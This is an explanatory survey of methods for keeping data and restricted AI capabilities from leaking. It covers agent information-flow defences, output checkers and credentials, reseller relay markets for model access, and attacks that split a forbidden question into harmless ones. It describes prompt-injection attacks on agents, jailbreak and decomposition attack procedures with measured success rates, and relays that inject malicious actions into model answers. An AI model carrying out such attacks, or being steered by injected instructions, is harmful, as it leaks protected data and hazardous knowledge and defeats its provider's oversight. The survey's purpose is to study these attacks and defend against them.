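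The FlowSeal system labels each record with its owner and runs ordinary code before every tool that writes or shares data. In the example, this code finds that Emily is not an approved recipient and that the agent has access to protected records, so it sends the records and the proposed text to a checker. The checker is a separate language model that does not receive Emily's request and returns only "safe" or "blocked". It blocks the diagnoses, and the agent writes something vague instead. If Emily asks for general advice on supporting Mark, the checker allows the reply.

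Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each. The shared-page trick extracted 52.2% of the sensitive items when the only defence was detailed written instructions to the agent, and 0.5% with FlowSeal. In another attack, Emily lists true and false claims about Mark and asks the agent to delete the false ones, so the remaining entries reveal the truth although the agent has written nothing. This implicit flow extracted 75.6% of the items under the written instructions and 2.3% under FlowSeal. In a smaller test of the deletion attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts, a defence that gave only advisory warnings leaked 34.7% and FlowSeal leaked nothing.

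FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless requests, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The gap was much larger in a separate test where disclosure was the right outcome and Mark was willing to consent if asked. FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the records, while the other defences delivered between 61% and 86%. The FlowSeal agent asked for consent less often.

FlowSeal's performance depends mostly on its checker. When Shim and colleagues replaced the checker with a rule that always blocks, the agent completed no harmless tasks, in a set-up where every recipient was unknown and nobody answered requests for consent. With a rule that always allows, the agent completed 79.4% of them but leaked 24.9% of the sensitive items. FlowSeal's security proof excludes mistakes by the checker, so it guarantees that each release is checked, but not that the checker decides correctly.

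Shim and colleagues also state that in FIDES the language model enforces the policy. This looks mistaken, since Costa and colleagues put the check in ordinary code outside the model. However, FIDES does not by default check the agent's replies to its own user, which is a gap for a product sold for its replies.

### Label creep and the permissive alternative

The drop from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks in the FIDES tests shows label creep. *APPA* (2026) describes the mechanism in its own system, where every value an agent takes in can only preserve or tighten the limits on what it does next. If Ana's agent reads ten emails sent to different groups of colleagues, only people who received all ten are allowed to see anything it writes afterwards, which might be only Ana. Reading one untrusted web page can likewise bar the agent from making payments for the rest of the conversation, even if the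 page had nothing to do with the payments.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving a model's answer only the labels of the documents that influenced it. The method first runs the model on all the documents. It then measures how likely the model is to give the same answer without the documents that have the strictest labels. If the answer is nearly as likely, the method runs the model again on the remaining documents and returns the new answer with their looser label.

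The second run is important for safety because it produces the returned text without the removed documents. A wrong or manipulated estimate of influence therefore makes the answer worse but doesn't put secret text into it. A small leak remains because whether the method can loosen the label depends on the answer it got from all the documents, including the secret ones. Someone who sees only that an answer was held back can infer that the secret documents would have changed it.

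Siddiqui and colleagues first tested the method on 64 invented questions with 14 documents each. It found exactly the right set of labels 86% of the time, while asking the model which documents it had used succeeded at most 13% of the time. On real and fake news articles, the method loosened the label in 39% to 57% of the cases where this was possible, assuming the search step had found the relevant articles. In 40 agent conversations, it gave a looser label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases.

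Other researchers measure influence more finely. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates in bits how strongly each passage of a prompt affects the output. In its example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the instruction contributes 82 bits to the hiring recommendation while the employer's criteria contribute 27. The paper's proof covers only small changes to a given prompt. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) traces influence that survives paraphrase, affects a decision or reappears from the agent's memory in a later session. Across 400 scenarios, its tool detected this influence substantially better than a method based on FIDES, but it audits an agent only after the agent has acted and doesn't block anything.

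### Putting the label on the model

These systems protect data that passes through a model, not the model's own capabilities. Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that the language model is trusted and public. To protect a restricted capability, a provider would have to treat the model itself as a labelled input.

Every output would then have the restricted label from the first call onwards. The permissive method can't loosen the label, because the model influenced everything it wrote. In the code scanner, a report of a serious flaw and a note thanking the customer for the upload would have the same label, so the label wouldn't help the firm decide which to send. Each release to an outside user would be a declassification, and the protection would depend entirely on the rule for allowing declassification.

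FlowSeal's checker can't easily supply that rule, because it compares a proposed message with a list of protected records. Nobody can write such a list for a skill like finding flaws in uploads, since the flaws may not be on record anywhere until the model finds them.

Labels still have some use inside the firm. They can force everything derived from the restricted model, including log files, support emails and the memory of other agents, through one exit. *SPA* (2026), for example, applies the same check to text shown to a user as to data sent to a tool, and also covers steps that run only if a secret condition holds. Marking uploads as untrusted also helps, because a comment in a customer's code then can't make the agent use tools outside its plan. The model still has to read the upload, though, so a customer might get an unrelated question answered in a free-text part of the report unless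 the firm requires a fixed format.

The provider's control ends when it sends the firm an answer as plain text. From then on, the label survives only if the firm's software keeps it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that checks both labels and recipients, and can require a person to approve sending a particular sensitive message to a particular recipient. Zhang states that the system does not prevent a trusted recipient from forwarding the data after delivery, which the scanner firm does as part of its business.

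### Releasing only what a public model would produce

One candidate for the missing rule adapts the second run in the permissive method. Before sending a report, the firm also runs the best public model on the same upload. It releases the restricted model's answer only if the public model gives the same one, so the release would not give away a restricted capability.

For an upload x, the restricted model's answer is r(x) and the public model's answer is p(x). We assume for now that both models are deterministic. The firm releases r(x) if it equals p(x) and withholds it otherwise. Outside users therefore receive only answers that the public model would have given, and the firm withholds every answer where the restricted model made a difference. Suppose the two models agree on 90 uploads out of 100. On eight of the other ten, the restricted model finds a flaw that the public model missed,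 and on two it corrects a false alarm. The firm withholds all ten of these reports, which are the only ones that could have justified paying for the restricted model.

The firm also has to decide what to send in those ten cases. If it sends nothing, its product does worse than a scanner built on the public model and still leaks information. A thief who gets no report can run the public model separately, see that it found no flaw, and conclude that the restricted model probably did. Sending p(x) instead would stop this leak, but that is noninterference again, and customers would gain nothing from the restricted model.

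In practice, language models do involve chance, and even one model seldom writes the same long report twice. The firm would have to compare findings rather than wording, and ask how often the public model reports a given finding. Suppose each report names one finding, and the firm releases it only if the public model would name it with probability at least δ. Since probabilities add up to at most 1, no more than 1/δ findings can qualify for any upload. Counting silence as one more possible reply, the restricted model's choice can convey at most

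log₂(1/δ + 1) bits.

For δ = 1%, this is about 6.7 bits.

This looser rule lets some of the restricted model's skill through. If the public model produces a finding once in a hundred tries, anyone can get it by asking often enough, but it comes mixed with many wrong ones. The restricted model picks out the right one. If findings are easy to test, this saves an outside user perhaps a hundred runs of a public model, but if they're hard to test, knowing which one is right may be most of the skill. Lowering δ makes the product more useful but leaks more, and the rule gives the firm no way to distinguish benefits to legitimate users from benefits to attackers.

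The comparison might still be useful for sorting reports. Those that match the public model can go out automatically, so the firm's reviewers can focus on the rest. The reviewers would need some other reason to release one of these, such as its contents or intended readers.

### Matching outputs to credentials

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that a classifier assign each output to a risk category and that the system release it only to users with verified credentials for that category. The dilemma is that the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on who asked for it and why, while current safeguards judge this mostly from the text of the request, which an attacker can make up. Everyday material would need no verification, but advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require proof that the user belongs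 to a suitable institution. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

A provider could start with existing technology, using a separate classifier to read each output. Wybitul worries that a classifier small enough to be fast may be less capable than the model it monitors, so someone could get the model to write things the classifier can't interpret. The suggested alternative is to build the classifier into the model as a set of small expert modules, one for each risky subject. During training, a technique called gradient routing would allow only virology examples, for instance, to change the virology module, while a gate would learn to switch that module on when virology comes up. When a user's question switches a module on, the system would check the user's credentials and stop the answer if they are missing. In theory, the model can't use the specialist knowledge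 without triggering the check.

The expert modules are only a concept so far, and Wybitul reports no experiments. He notes that gradient routing has shown promise in smaller models but needs testing in large ones, particularly with gates. Developers would also have to fix the modules' risk categories before the model's initial training, so adding a category later would be awkward. Wybitul leaves the verification levels, the choice of categories and a tolerable rate of false alarms to future work.

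A harder problem for the scanner is that Wybitul treats the person with the credential and the person who reads the answer as the same. When the firm's software calls the restricted model, it presents the firm's credential and passes the check. The answer then goes into a report for someone the provider has never verified. The check would pass whether that reader was the shopkeeper or the thief. A perfect classifier wouldn't change this, because it would correctly recognise advanced cybersecurity and find that the firm has permission.

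The provider could also require a credential for the reader, as FIDES requires every recipient of a message to be on the list of readers. This would stop the thief, unless they work for a suitable institution, but it would also stop the shopkeeper, who has no institution to vouch for them and only wants to know whether their own website is safe. The firm would also have to tell the provider truthfully who its readers are, which doesn't happen with some products.

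A narrower credential for the product seems more workable. The provider could approve the firm to release one kind of output under one condition, such as flaws in code that the customer has proved they own. The shopkeeper could then get a report without an institutional affiliation, while the thief couldn't get a report on the shopkeeper's website. But proof of ownership is weak protection when many people run the same software. If the shopkeeper's site runs on a popular open-source shop system, the thief can legitimately install and scan their own copy, and any flaw in it is also a flaw in the shopkeeper's site.

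## Support bots and resellers that pass requests through

A provider can approve a firm for one product, but it can't easily check that the firm's account serves only that product. Some firms allow other uses by mistake, and some operators open accounts to resell them. In both cases, outside users can send requests to the model through someone else's account.

### How a support bot lets strangers in

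Suppose an online shoe shop puts a chat window on its website, and a visitor asks about a parcel. The shop's software adds background to the question, such as the returns policy, and sends everything to a language model under the shop's account. The model writes a reply, the software displays it, and the model's provider bills the shop.

If the visitor pastes in a broken computer program and asks for a repair, the model will probably fix it unless the shop has done something to prevent this, since the same model fixes code for programmers elsewhere. The visitor gets free use of a general model, while the provider's records show only a request from a shoe shop. The limits that slow someone guessing a PIN are missing here, because the visitor can ask anything and the model replies in free text.

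People seek out bots like this. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Matt Lenhard (2026) describes working on an AI gateway, a service that passes requests to several providers. Abusers first opened accounts in bulk to collect free credit, then turned to the company's support chatbot. Lenhard lists unguarded support bots among the regular sources of resold access. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was already wary of putting AI applications online because he feared large bills, and he became warier after reading Lenhard's article.

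What leaks depends on the account's permissions. If the shop uses an ordinary public model, visitors get nothing they couldn't buy for themselves, unless they live in a country the provider excludes. But some accounts have wider permissions. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page of developer documentation, mentions a special access programme that offers life science organisations a less restricted version of its services. If one of these organisations ran its public help desk with the same permission, visitors might get the less restricted version too. The organisation can easily avoid this by using a public model for the help desk, which doesn't need the extra capability.

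### The market in transfer stations

Resellers pass requests through on purpose. The largest known market serves China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models. Developers there buy access from "transfer stations" (中转站), servers abroad that forward a customer's request under another account and return the answer. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the trade in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026.

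Lenhard divides the market into four layers. Merchants supply accounts and payment cards. Pools combine many accounts, so service continues when a provider closes one of them. Transfer stations, or relays, sell access to the public and handle billing and customer support. Buyers include students, professors, programmers, companies and smaller resellers. Some operators run both a pool and a relay, but Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain. If a provider shuts down one operator, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can appear within hours.

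Pools also draw on other companies' products built on the models, such as coding tools, because resold access works the same way wherever it comes from. Some of the resold access is stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets in credentials for AI models, and victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. A permitted user can therefore become a relay through carelessness or stolen credentials as well as dishonesty.

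Resellers charge far less than the official price. Qian says they usually charge one yuan (about 14 US cents) for usage that officially costs a dollar. Lenhard ranked 49 relays by their median discount, and the top ten charged 94% to 98% less than the official price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about two cents per dollar of usage. (Lenhard's article gives this as $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, which seems to be a mistake.) The identity-management company Okta found a service that charged 5% to 15% of the official price and had 881 registered users.

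The discounts come partly from free trial credit and from flat-rate subscriptions that sellers split among many customers. Stolen cards account for an unknown share of the rest. An operator interviewed in China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) had seen prices as low as 3% of the official rate, and thought that anyone whose costs are below a tenth of that rate is mostly using illicit sources.

To estimate the market's size, the security company Team Cymru counted relay servers. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000, according to Markovic (2026) in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, so no single hosting company could remove most of them. The count covers servers rather than businesses, and some may be private, since Qian mentions developers who built their own relay to avoid handing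 their data to a stranger.

Team Cymru also examined traffic through 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days, more than 4,000 IP addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to the relays and downloaded more than 7 terabytes. Seventeen of the relays sent about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic's API and received 1.4 gigabytes. The researchers thought this traffic could fit automated, large-scale querying, but they couldn't read the requests. An ordinary coding agent also sends much more than it receives, because it resends files and earlier messages with each request.

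*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, describes resellers who advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment through WeChat or Alipay. The article opens with an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to American models. That detail comes from The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which attributes it to one occupant of the building.

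*How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (Chainalysis, 2026) surveyed 100 services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspects are Chinese rose above normal in the days after American companies released models. Demand therefore seems to follow new models, though the data aren't enough to confirm why payments rose.

### Selling the conversations

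A relay's operator can keep a full copy of every request and reply. When the customer is using a coding agent, the copy may include valuable training data, such as a company's source code, the model's attempts to fix it and signs of which attempt worked. The copies remain after the account is closed, and someone who buys them can try to train a model on them without ever sending a request.

Limited evidence suggests that operators sell conversations. Qian reports that several Chinese developers have said publicly that cheap access mainly serves to attract customers and that the profit comes from the logs, but considers systematic selling unverified. Qian also found datasets of unclear origin containing Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

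On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relays keep users' data and sell it to AI developers for training. Shao Shiwei, a lawyer in Shanghai, told China Newsweek that people package entire programming conversations for sale, and that these sales let relays charge so little. Lenhard quotes an anonymous forum user who valued the distillation business at several billion yuan. None of these sources named a buyer. American agencies separately accuse Chinese AI companies of large-scale campaigns to distill American models.

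### What the relays really deliver

Most of these reports take the sellers' word for which model they sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the sellers' claims were true. The researchers, mostly based at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, call the services "shadow APIs".

To find shadow APIs, the team began with papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 sent requests to at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated this until no new services appeared. It found 17 services, which 187 academic papers had used. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services later closed.

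The team tested only three of the services in depth, choosing popular ones that were open to the public and sold a good range of models. Between September and December 2025, it compared eight models on each service with the official versions.

One test used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends a model a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In a trial where the researchers knew the true model, the tool was right 96% of the time. On the real services, 11 of the 24 combinations (45.83%) looked like a different model from the one advertised:

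| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as advertised | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as advertised |
| GPT-5-mini | as advertised | as advertised | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | as advertised |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | as advertised | as advertised | as advertised |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | as advertised | as advertised | as advertised |
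| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as advertised | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as advertised | DeepSeek-Chat |

Six of the mismatches point to a weaker model than the customer ordered, such as Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, sold as GPT-4o-mini. Four point to a newer or larger model, and one points to another version of the same model.

Some of the fingerprint results may be wrong. Services A and E seemed to answer GPT-5 requests with GLM-4-9B, another small open model, but on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is much smaller than they would expect from such a weak model. The services may have changed models between tests, or the tool may have misidentified the models.

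A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee good answers. Gemini-2.5-flash's fingerprint matched on all three services, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 83.82% on the official API to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers used the real model but reduced its reasoning to save money. Qian cites the same drop as evidence of model swapping, but the fingerprints don't support that. Paying more didn't protect customers, because price didn't predict how much accuracy they lost.

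So advertised access overstates how much capability actually leaks, though by less than the 45.83% might suggest. Six combinations appeared to use a weaker model. Gemini-2.5-flash did badly on all three services, and Gemini-2.5-pro lost 40 percentage points on AIME at service A. By this rough count, ten of the 24 combinations showed signs of delivering less than advertised. In most of the others, customers seem to have received something close to the model they paid for, or a better one.

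The relays could also be less useful than the official API for getting forbidden answers. Zhang and colleagues tried known jailbreaks on several models and scored how harmful the replies were. With the most effective jailbreak, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the relays. Results for the other models varied.

Relay customers take other risks too. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 relays, nine of which inserted malicious actions into the model's answers and 18 of which abused credentials that passed through them.

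Three services popular with academics in 2025 can't represent the whole market a year later. Buyers also have better ways to check what they are getting. *KBF* (2026), for example, presents a fingerprinting method based on the limits of a model's knowledge and tests it on real relays. If such checks drive out the fakes, customers will get better value, but they will also get more of the restricted capability.

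### Defences that rely on an honest company

A company whose bot has accidentally become a relay has a good reason to fix it, since it pays the bill.

A shoe retailer can start by telling its support bot's model to discuss only shoes, parcels and returns. This costs almost nothing but is weak, because the visitor's text goes to the same model as the instruction, and written instructions alone did poorly in the FlowSeal experiments. A separate filter can check each question before the model answers it, but this adds cost and delay, and the filter will sometimes turn away a real customer with an unusual question, such as whether a boot would survive a month in Nepal. A visitor might also get past the filter by hiding an unrelated request in a question about shoes.

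A fixed output format gives a firmer guarantee. If a shop's bot can only choose among 200 prewritten replies, someone who asks it to repair a program will get one of those replies, even if they fool the model. The shop will need staff to answer questions it didn't anticipate. That is tolerable for a support desk but not for a product that customers buy for its original writing.

Spending caps limit total usage. Willison wants AI providers to offer strict caps, so that an application stops working as soon as it reaches an amount its owner has set. Suppose the shop's customers normally use $20 of the model a day and the shop sets a cap of $30. An intruder can't cost the shop more than $30 a day, but once spending reaches the cap, the bot stops for real customers as well. Lenhard describes attackers who send floods of requests just to run up a company's bill, and a cap would let them shut the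 bot down. Caps are also much better at stopping resellers than thieves, because a reseller needs a lot of usage, while one dangerous answer may cost only a few cents.

The company can also help the provider tell its visitors apart. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that products send a "safety identifier" with each request. This code stays the same for each user and can be a hash of an email address, or a session number for visitors who haven't logged in. If one of the shop's 5,000 visitors keeps asking for malware, OpenAI can block that visitor and leave the shop's account open.

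Intermediaries also support these user codes. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how a company can pass them on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models under one account, warns in its documentation that without a code, all of a customer's users share one identity, so a block triggered by one user can affect the whole account.

Identifying visitors by a hashed email address or a session number takes little engineering work but reduces their privacy somewhat. A hash hides an email address from a casual reader, but anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Session numbers reveal less, but they are less useful because a blocked visitor may only need to start a new session.

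All four defences fail if the permitted user is dishonest. A reseller's product is unrestricted access, so it won't limit the task or the format, and it has no reason to set a cap below what it can sell. It can also invent identifiers, which the provider can't check against real people because it never deals with the reseller's customers. The provider can only treat identifiers from an untrusted company as claims and look for traffic that doesn't fit them.

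### Defences against a dishonest one

Providers can verify who opens an account. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian describes how suppliers get around such checks with AI-generated documents and faces or with real people. Agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to complete the verification in person. A similar trade arose earlier around the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, where iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. Someone can later reuse the recruits' faces to open fraudulent financial accounts in their names.

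Even a perfect identity check shows who holds the account, not who is asking the question. One relay operator told China Newsweek that a single account had served several dozen people in a day. That account could belong to a real, eligible person who passed every check.

Okta recommends passkeys (login credentials tied to a physical device) and credentials that expire quickly, and it sells systems for managing both. It says it hasn't seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks and argues that they make bulk registration by bots too expensive, but it accepts that they won't stop a determined person from opening an account. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a stolen key, but a dishonest account holder can keep renewing them.

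Ownership rules apply to companies rather than individuals. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cites reports that Ant Group, ByteDance and others had used overseas entities and cloud services to get around Anthropic's restrictions. The technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元, 2026) reports in *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* that some employees also opened personal accounts abroad with their companies' financial support.

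An ownership rule excludes overseas subsidiaries however they intend to use the model, and the provider has to trace who owns each customer. The rule also does little against relays. Zhang and colleagues couldn't identify a responsible company behind most of the relays they found, so there was no ownership to check.

Providers can also look for signs of relaying. Xinzhiyuan reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained hidden code that checked the computer's time zone when a user had set a custom address for requests. If the result looked suspicious, the program replaced punctuation in the date line of its instructions with near-identical characters. This was a covert channel of the sort Lampson described, but the provider used it to watch its customers. An Anthropic employee confirmed the experiment and said the company would remove it, and Okta also mentions the system and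 its planned removal. Anthropic lost some trust over the experiment, and a time zone is poor evidence because many people in Asia are entitled to use Claude.

Relays mostly sell models that anyone in a supported country can buy. A model restricted to a few dozen vetted organisations should be easier to protect, because merchants can't register accounts for it in bulk, and the provider can learn what normal use looks like for each customer. But a vetted organisation can still have a dishonest employee, a stolen key or a support bot that passes anyone's requests through to the model.

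### The cost to honest users in excluded countries

A student in Beijing can't get a Claude account by giving a true address, but often can by lying or paying a relay service. Stricter identity checks therefore exclude truthful applicants first and leave the market to people who can get better forgeries.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes a policy, in effect since 12 November 2026, that makes people in unsupported regions, including China, ineligible. Some users reported that Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. These reports don't establish where the users lived, so it isn't clear whether any were Chinese citizens living in a country where they were eligible. Xinzhiyuan also reports that many individual and team accounts were closed without warning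 in late June and early July.

People who use relays give up their privacy and can't be sure which model they are using, which is a particular problem for research. Most of the researchers behind the 187 papers Zhang and colleagues found are at institutions in regions such as China, and some may have published results about a model they never tested. Zhang and colleagues propose sponsored research access and cheaper academic pricing where export controls allow it, and collaborations in which co-authors in supported countries run the queries. Researchers who don't need the most capable models can run an open one on their own computers and know exactly which model produced their results.

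## Splitting a forbidden question into permitted ones

An outside user may get forbidden knowledge from a product by asking permitted questions and combining the answers, even if the product follows every rule. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) develops a theory of this kind of attacker, the inferential adversary, and tests an automated version on language models.

A fraudster, for example, might want to know how to swindle elderly people. A model with ordinary safety training refuses that question, but it will describe common scams against the elderly, because families and banks need to know about them, and it will explain how to gain someone's trust. The fraudster can put a plan together from these answers, and a filter that blocked them would also keep them from people trying to protect a relative.

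### Forcing an answer and inferring one

Most research on misuse concerns what Glukhov and colleagues call a security adversary, who tries to force the model to produce a forbidden output. The usual method is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Each question has a set of forbidden outputs, and the attacker scores 1 if the model's answer is in the set and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if no attacker can score 1.

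An inferential adversary doesn't need any forbidden output, because they can work out the answer to a forbidden question by combining the answers to permitted ones. The harm depends on how much the attacker learns in total. A model can therefore be perfectly secure against jailbreaks and still help such an attacker a great deal. A filter that judges one answer at a time won't catch this, because each answer is harmless by itself.

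The automated attack uses two models. The attacker controls the smaller one, which lacks the knowledge to answer the forbidden question. The larger "victim" model has more knowledge, but it has safety filters on its inputs and outputs.

1. The small model reads the forbidden question and writes three harmless sub-questions that would help to answer it.
2. The large model answers each sub-question in a separate conversation, so it never sees them together.
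3. The small model adds the useful part of each answer to its notes.
4. It reads the notes, writes three more sub-questions and collects those answers too.
5. It answers the original question from its notes.

Glukhov and colleagues compared this with PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which the small model keeps rewriting a single prompt until the large model answers the forbidden question directly. Each attack was limited to six prompts.

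The test questions came from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for measuring hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers kept only the questions that a safety filter flagged as unsafe, 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. Because the answer options are fixed, the researchers could measure the probability the small model assigned to the right answer before and after the attack.

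### Measuring what the attacker learned

They call their measure impermissible information leakage. If p is the probability that the attacker gives to the correct forbidden answer, the leak is

p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)].

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a question has four options and the attacker starts with no idea, so p(before) is 0.25. If the attack raises this to 0.9, the leak is

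0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.25) ≈ 0.9 × 1.28 ≈ 1.15 nats.

Nobody who starts from 0.25 can gain more than ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

The factor in front of the logarithm distinguishes cases that the logarithm alone would score the same, such as a rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. After the first rise the attacker nearly knows the answer, while after the second the attacker is still almost certainly wrong. With the factor, the scores are 1.98 and 0.02 nats. Unlike the bit counts for the password checker, this measure includes only information about the forbidden answer.

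This measure barely penalises mistakes, which makes its average over many questions unreliable. A model that responded to any text by becoming certain of one of the four options at random would score 1.39 nats when it was right, a quarter of the time, and 0 when it was wrong. It would average 0.35 nats, although its answers would be no better than guesses. An average of a few tenths of a nat is therefore weak evidence that the attacker learned anything from an attack.

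### What the experiments found

The table gives the average leak reported in the 2024 version of the paper, with standard errors, and the average number of times the filters flagged something during one attack. The attacks targeted Llama 3.1 70B.

| Attack | Attacker's model | Leak, biology | Leak, chemistry | Flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
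| Splitting | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Splitting did better than PAIR in all four comparisons, but only three of the differences were statistically significant (p = 0.034 and 0.0055 in biology, and 0.0004 in chemistry with the Llama model). The fourth, in chemistry with the Mistral model, had a p-value of 0.317. If the two attacks were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time, so this comparison doesn't show that splitting works better.

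The conference version, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2025), reports larger experiments with four victim models and 126 questions in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in computer security. Splitting again leaked more on average than PAIR. One victim had gone through unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, which cut its score on WMDP's biology questions from 82% to 44%. The attack still worked about as well against it. The team lacked the resources to tune the unlearning, so a better version might have been more effective.

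Many sub-questions failed because they lacked context, such as one that asked for the value of a variable without including the program. Other forbidden questions, such as those about a single measured number, had no easier parts that lead to the answer, so the small model simply asked for the number. Glukhov and colleagues think such questions are more common in the chemistry set, which may explain the lower scores there. An isolated fact is therefore harder to extract this way than a conclusion that someone can reach by reasoning.

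All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested somewhat newer models on 50 biology questions that well-protected models refused and weak models got wrong. GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and the best splitting attack to 50.6%. The jump from 1.3% overstates the gain, because GPT-5 refused nearly all the direct questions, and guessing among the four options would get 25% right.

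Splitting helped much less against models that rarely refused. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly answered 78% of the questions when asked directly and about 82% when the questions were split. On ordinary questions that the strong model was willing to answer, splitting made the results worse. So the benefit comes from getting around refusals rather than from working in smaller steps.

### Limiting leakage on average

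Because blocking forbidden outputs isn't enough, Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting the leak itself, an approach they call information censorship. The provider sets a limit, ε, on the expected leak, averaged over all the replies the system might return. The limit must hold whatever questions the attacker asks, and for the starting beliefs of every attacker on a list of possible attackers. Only increased confidence in forbidden answers counts as a leak, so an attacker who becomes sure of a harmless falsehood hasn't exceeded the limit.

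Randomised response, adapted from a method for protecting people's privacy in surveys, is one way to meet the limit. The system returns the model's real answer with probability t, and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. The provider sets

t = ε / (the largest expected leak from any single question),

or t = 1 if the ratio is above 1. Suppose the most revealing question leaks 1 nat and the provider allows 0.1. Then t is 0.1, and the product answers one question in ten. If an empty reply is worth nothing to honest customers, they get exactly a tenth of the benefit they would otherwise have had. Since t depends on the worst possible question, this applies to every question that goes through the mechanism, including those about shoes.

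Leaks also add up. If each reply meets the limit, the total expected leak from k questions is at most

kε + a term for dependence between the replies.

This extra term is zero if the replies are independent once the true answer is fixed. Even then, ten questions at 0.1 nats each may leak 1 nat, as much as one uncensored answer. To keep the total for six questions within 0.1 nats, the product in this example could answer only one question in 60.

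When replies do depend on each other, adding up their separate leaks can greatly underestimate the total. Suppose the secret is a four-digit PIN. One reply is a random four-digit number, and the other is the PIN plus that number, keeping only the last four digits. Each reply alone is a random number, so a provider that checked them separately would find no leak. But subtracting the first from the second, and adding 10,000 if the result is negative, gives the PIN.

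An attacker who gets an empty reply can also ask again. If t is 0.1, someone who asks the same question 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one real answer. The provider has to count these attempts, which means it has to know which ones come from the same person.

### Why safety costs usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for any mechanism that keeps the expected leak from one reply within ε. They consider an honest user who has a question of their own, and measure usefulness by how much information the user gains about it. This gain is at most

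ε + U + C.

U is how uncertain someone who already knew the forbidden answer would still be about the honest user's question. C is how much the attacker learns about permitted conclusions from the same reply. The bound uses the smallest value of U + C over all forbidden questions and all attackers on the provider's list, so forbidding more questions can lower the bound but never raise it.

For a customer who asks about shoes, U is large, because knowing how to break into a website doesn't help anyone choose boots, so the bound hardly restricts the product. But the shopkeeper who scans their own website wants to know where the flaw is, which is exactly what the thief wants to know. U is then zero, and the shopkeeper can learn at most ε + C. C leaves some room for reports that part of a program is sound, because they don't help anyone break in. For reports of flaws, the result is much the same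 as under the relaxed form of noninterference.

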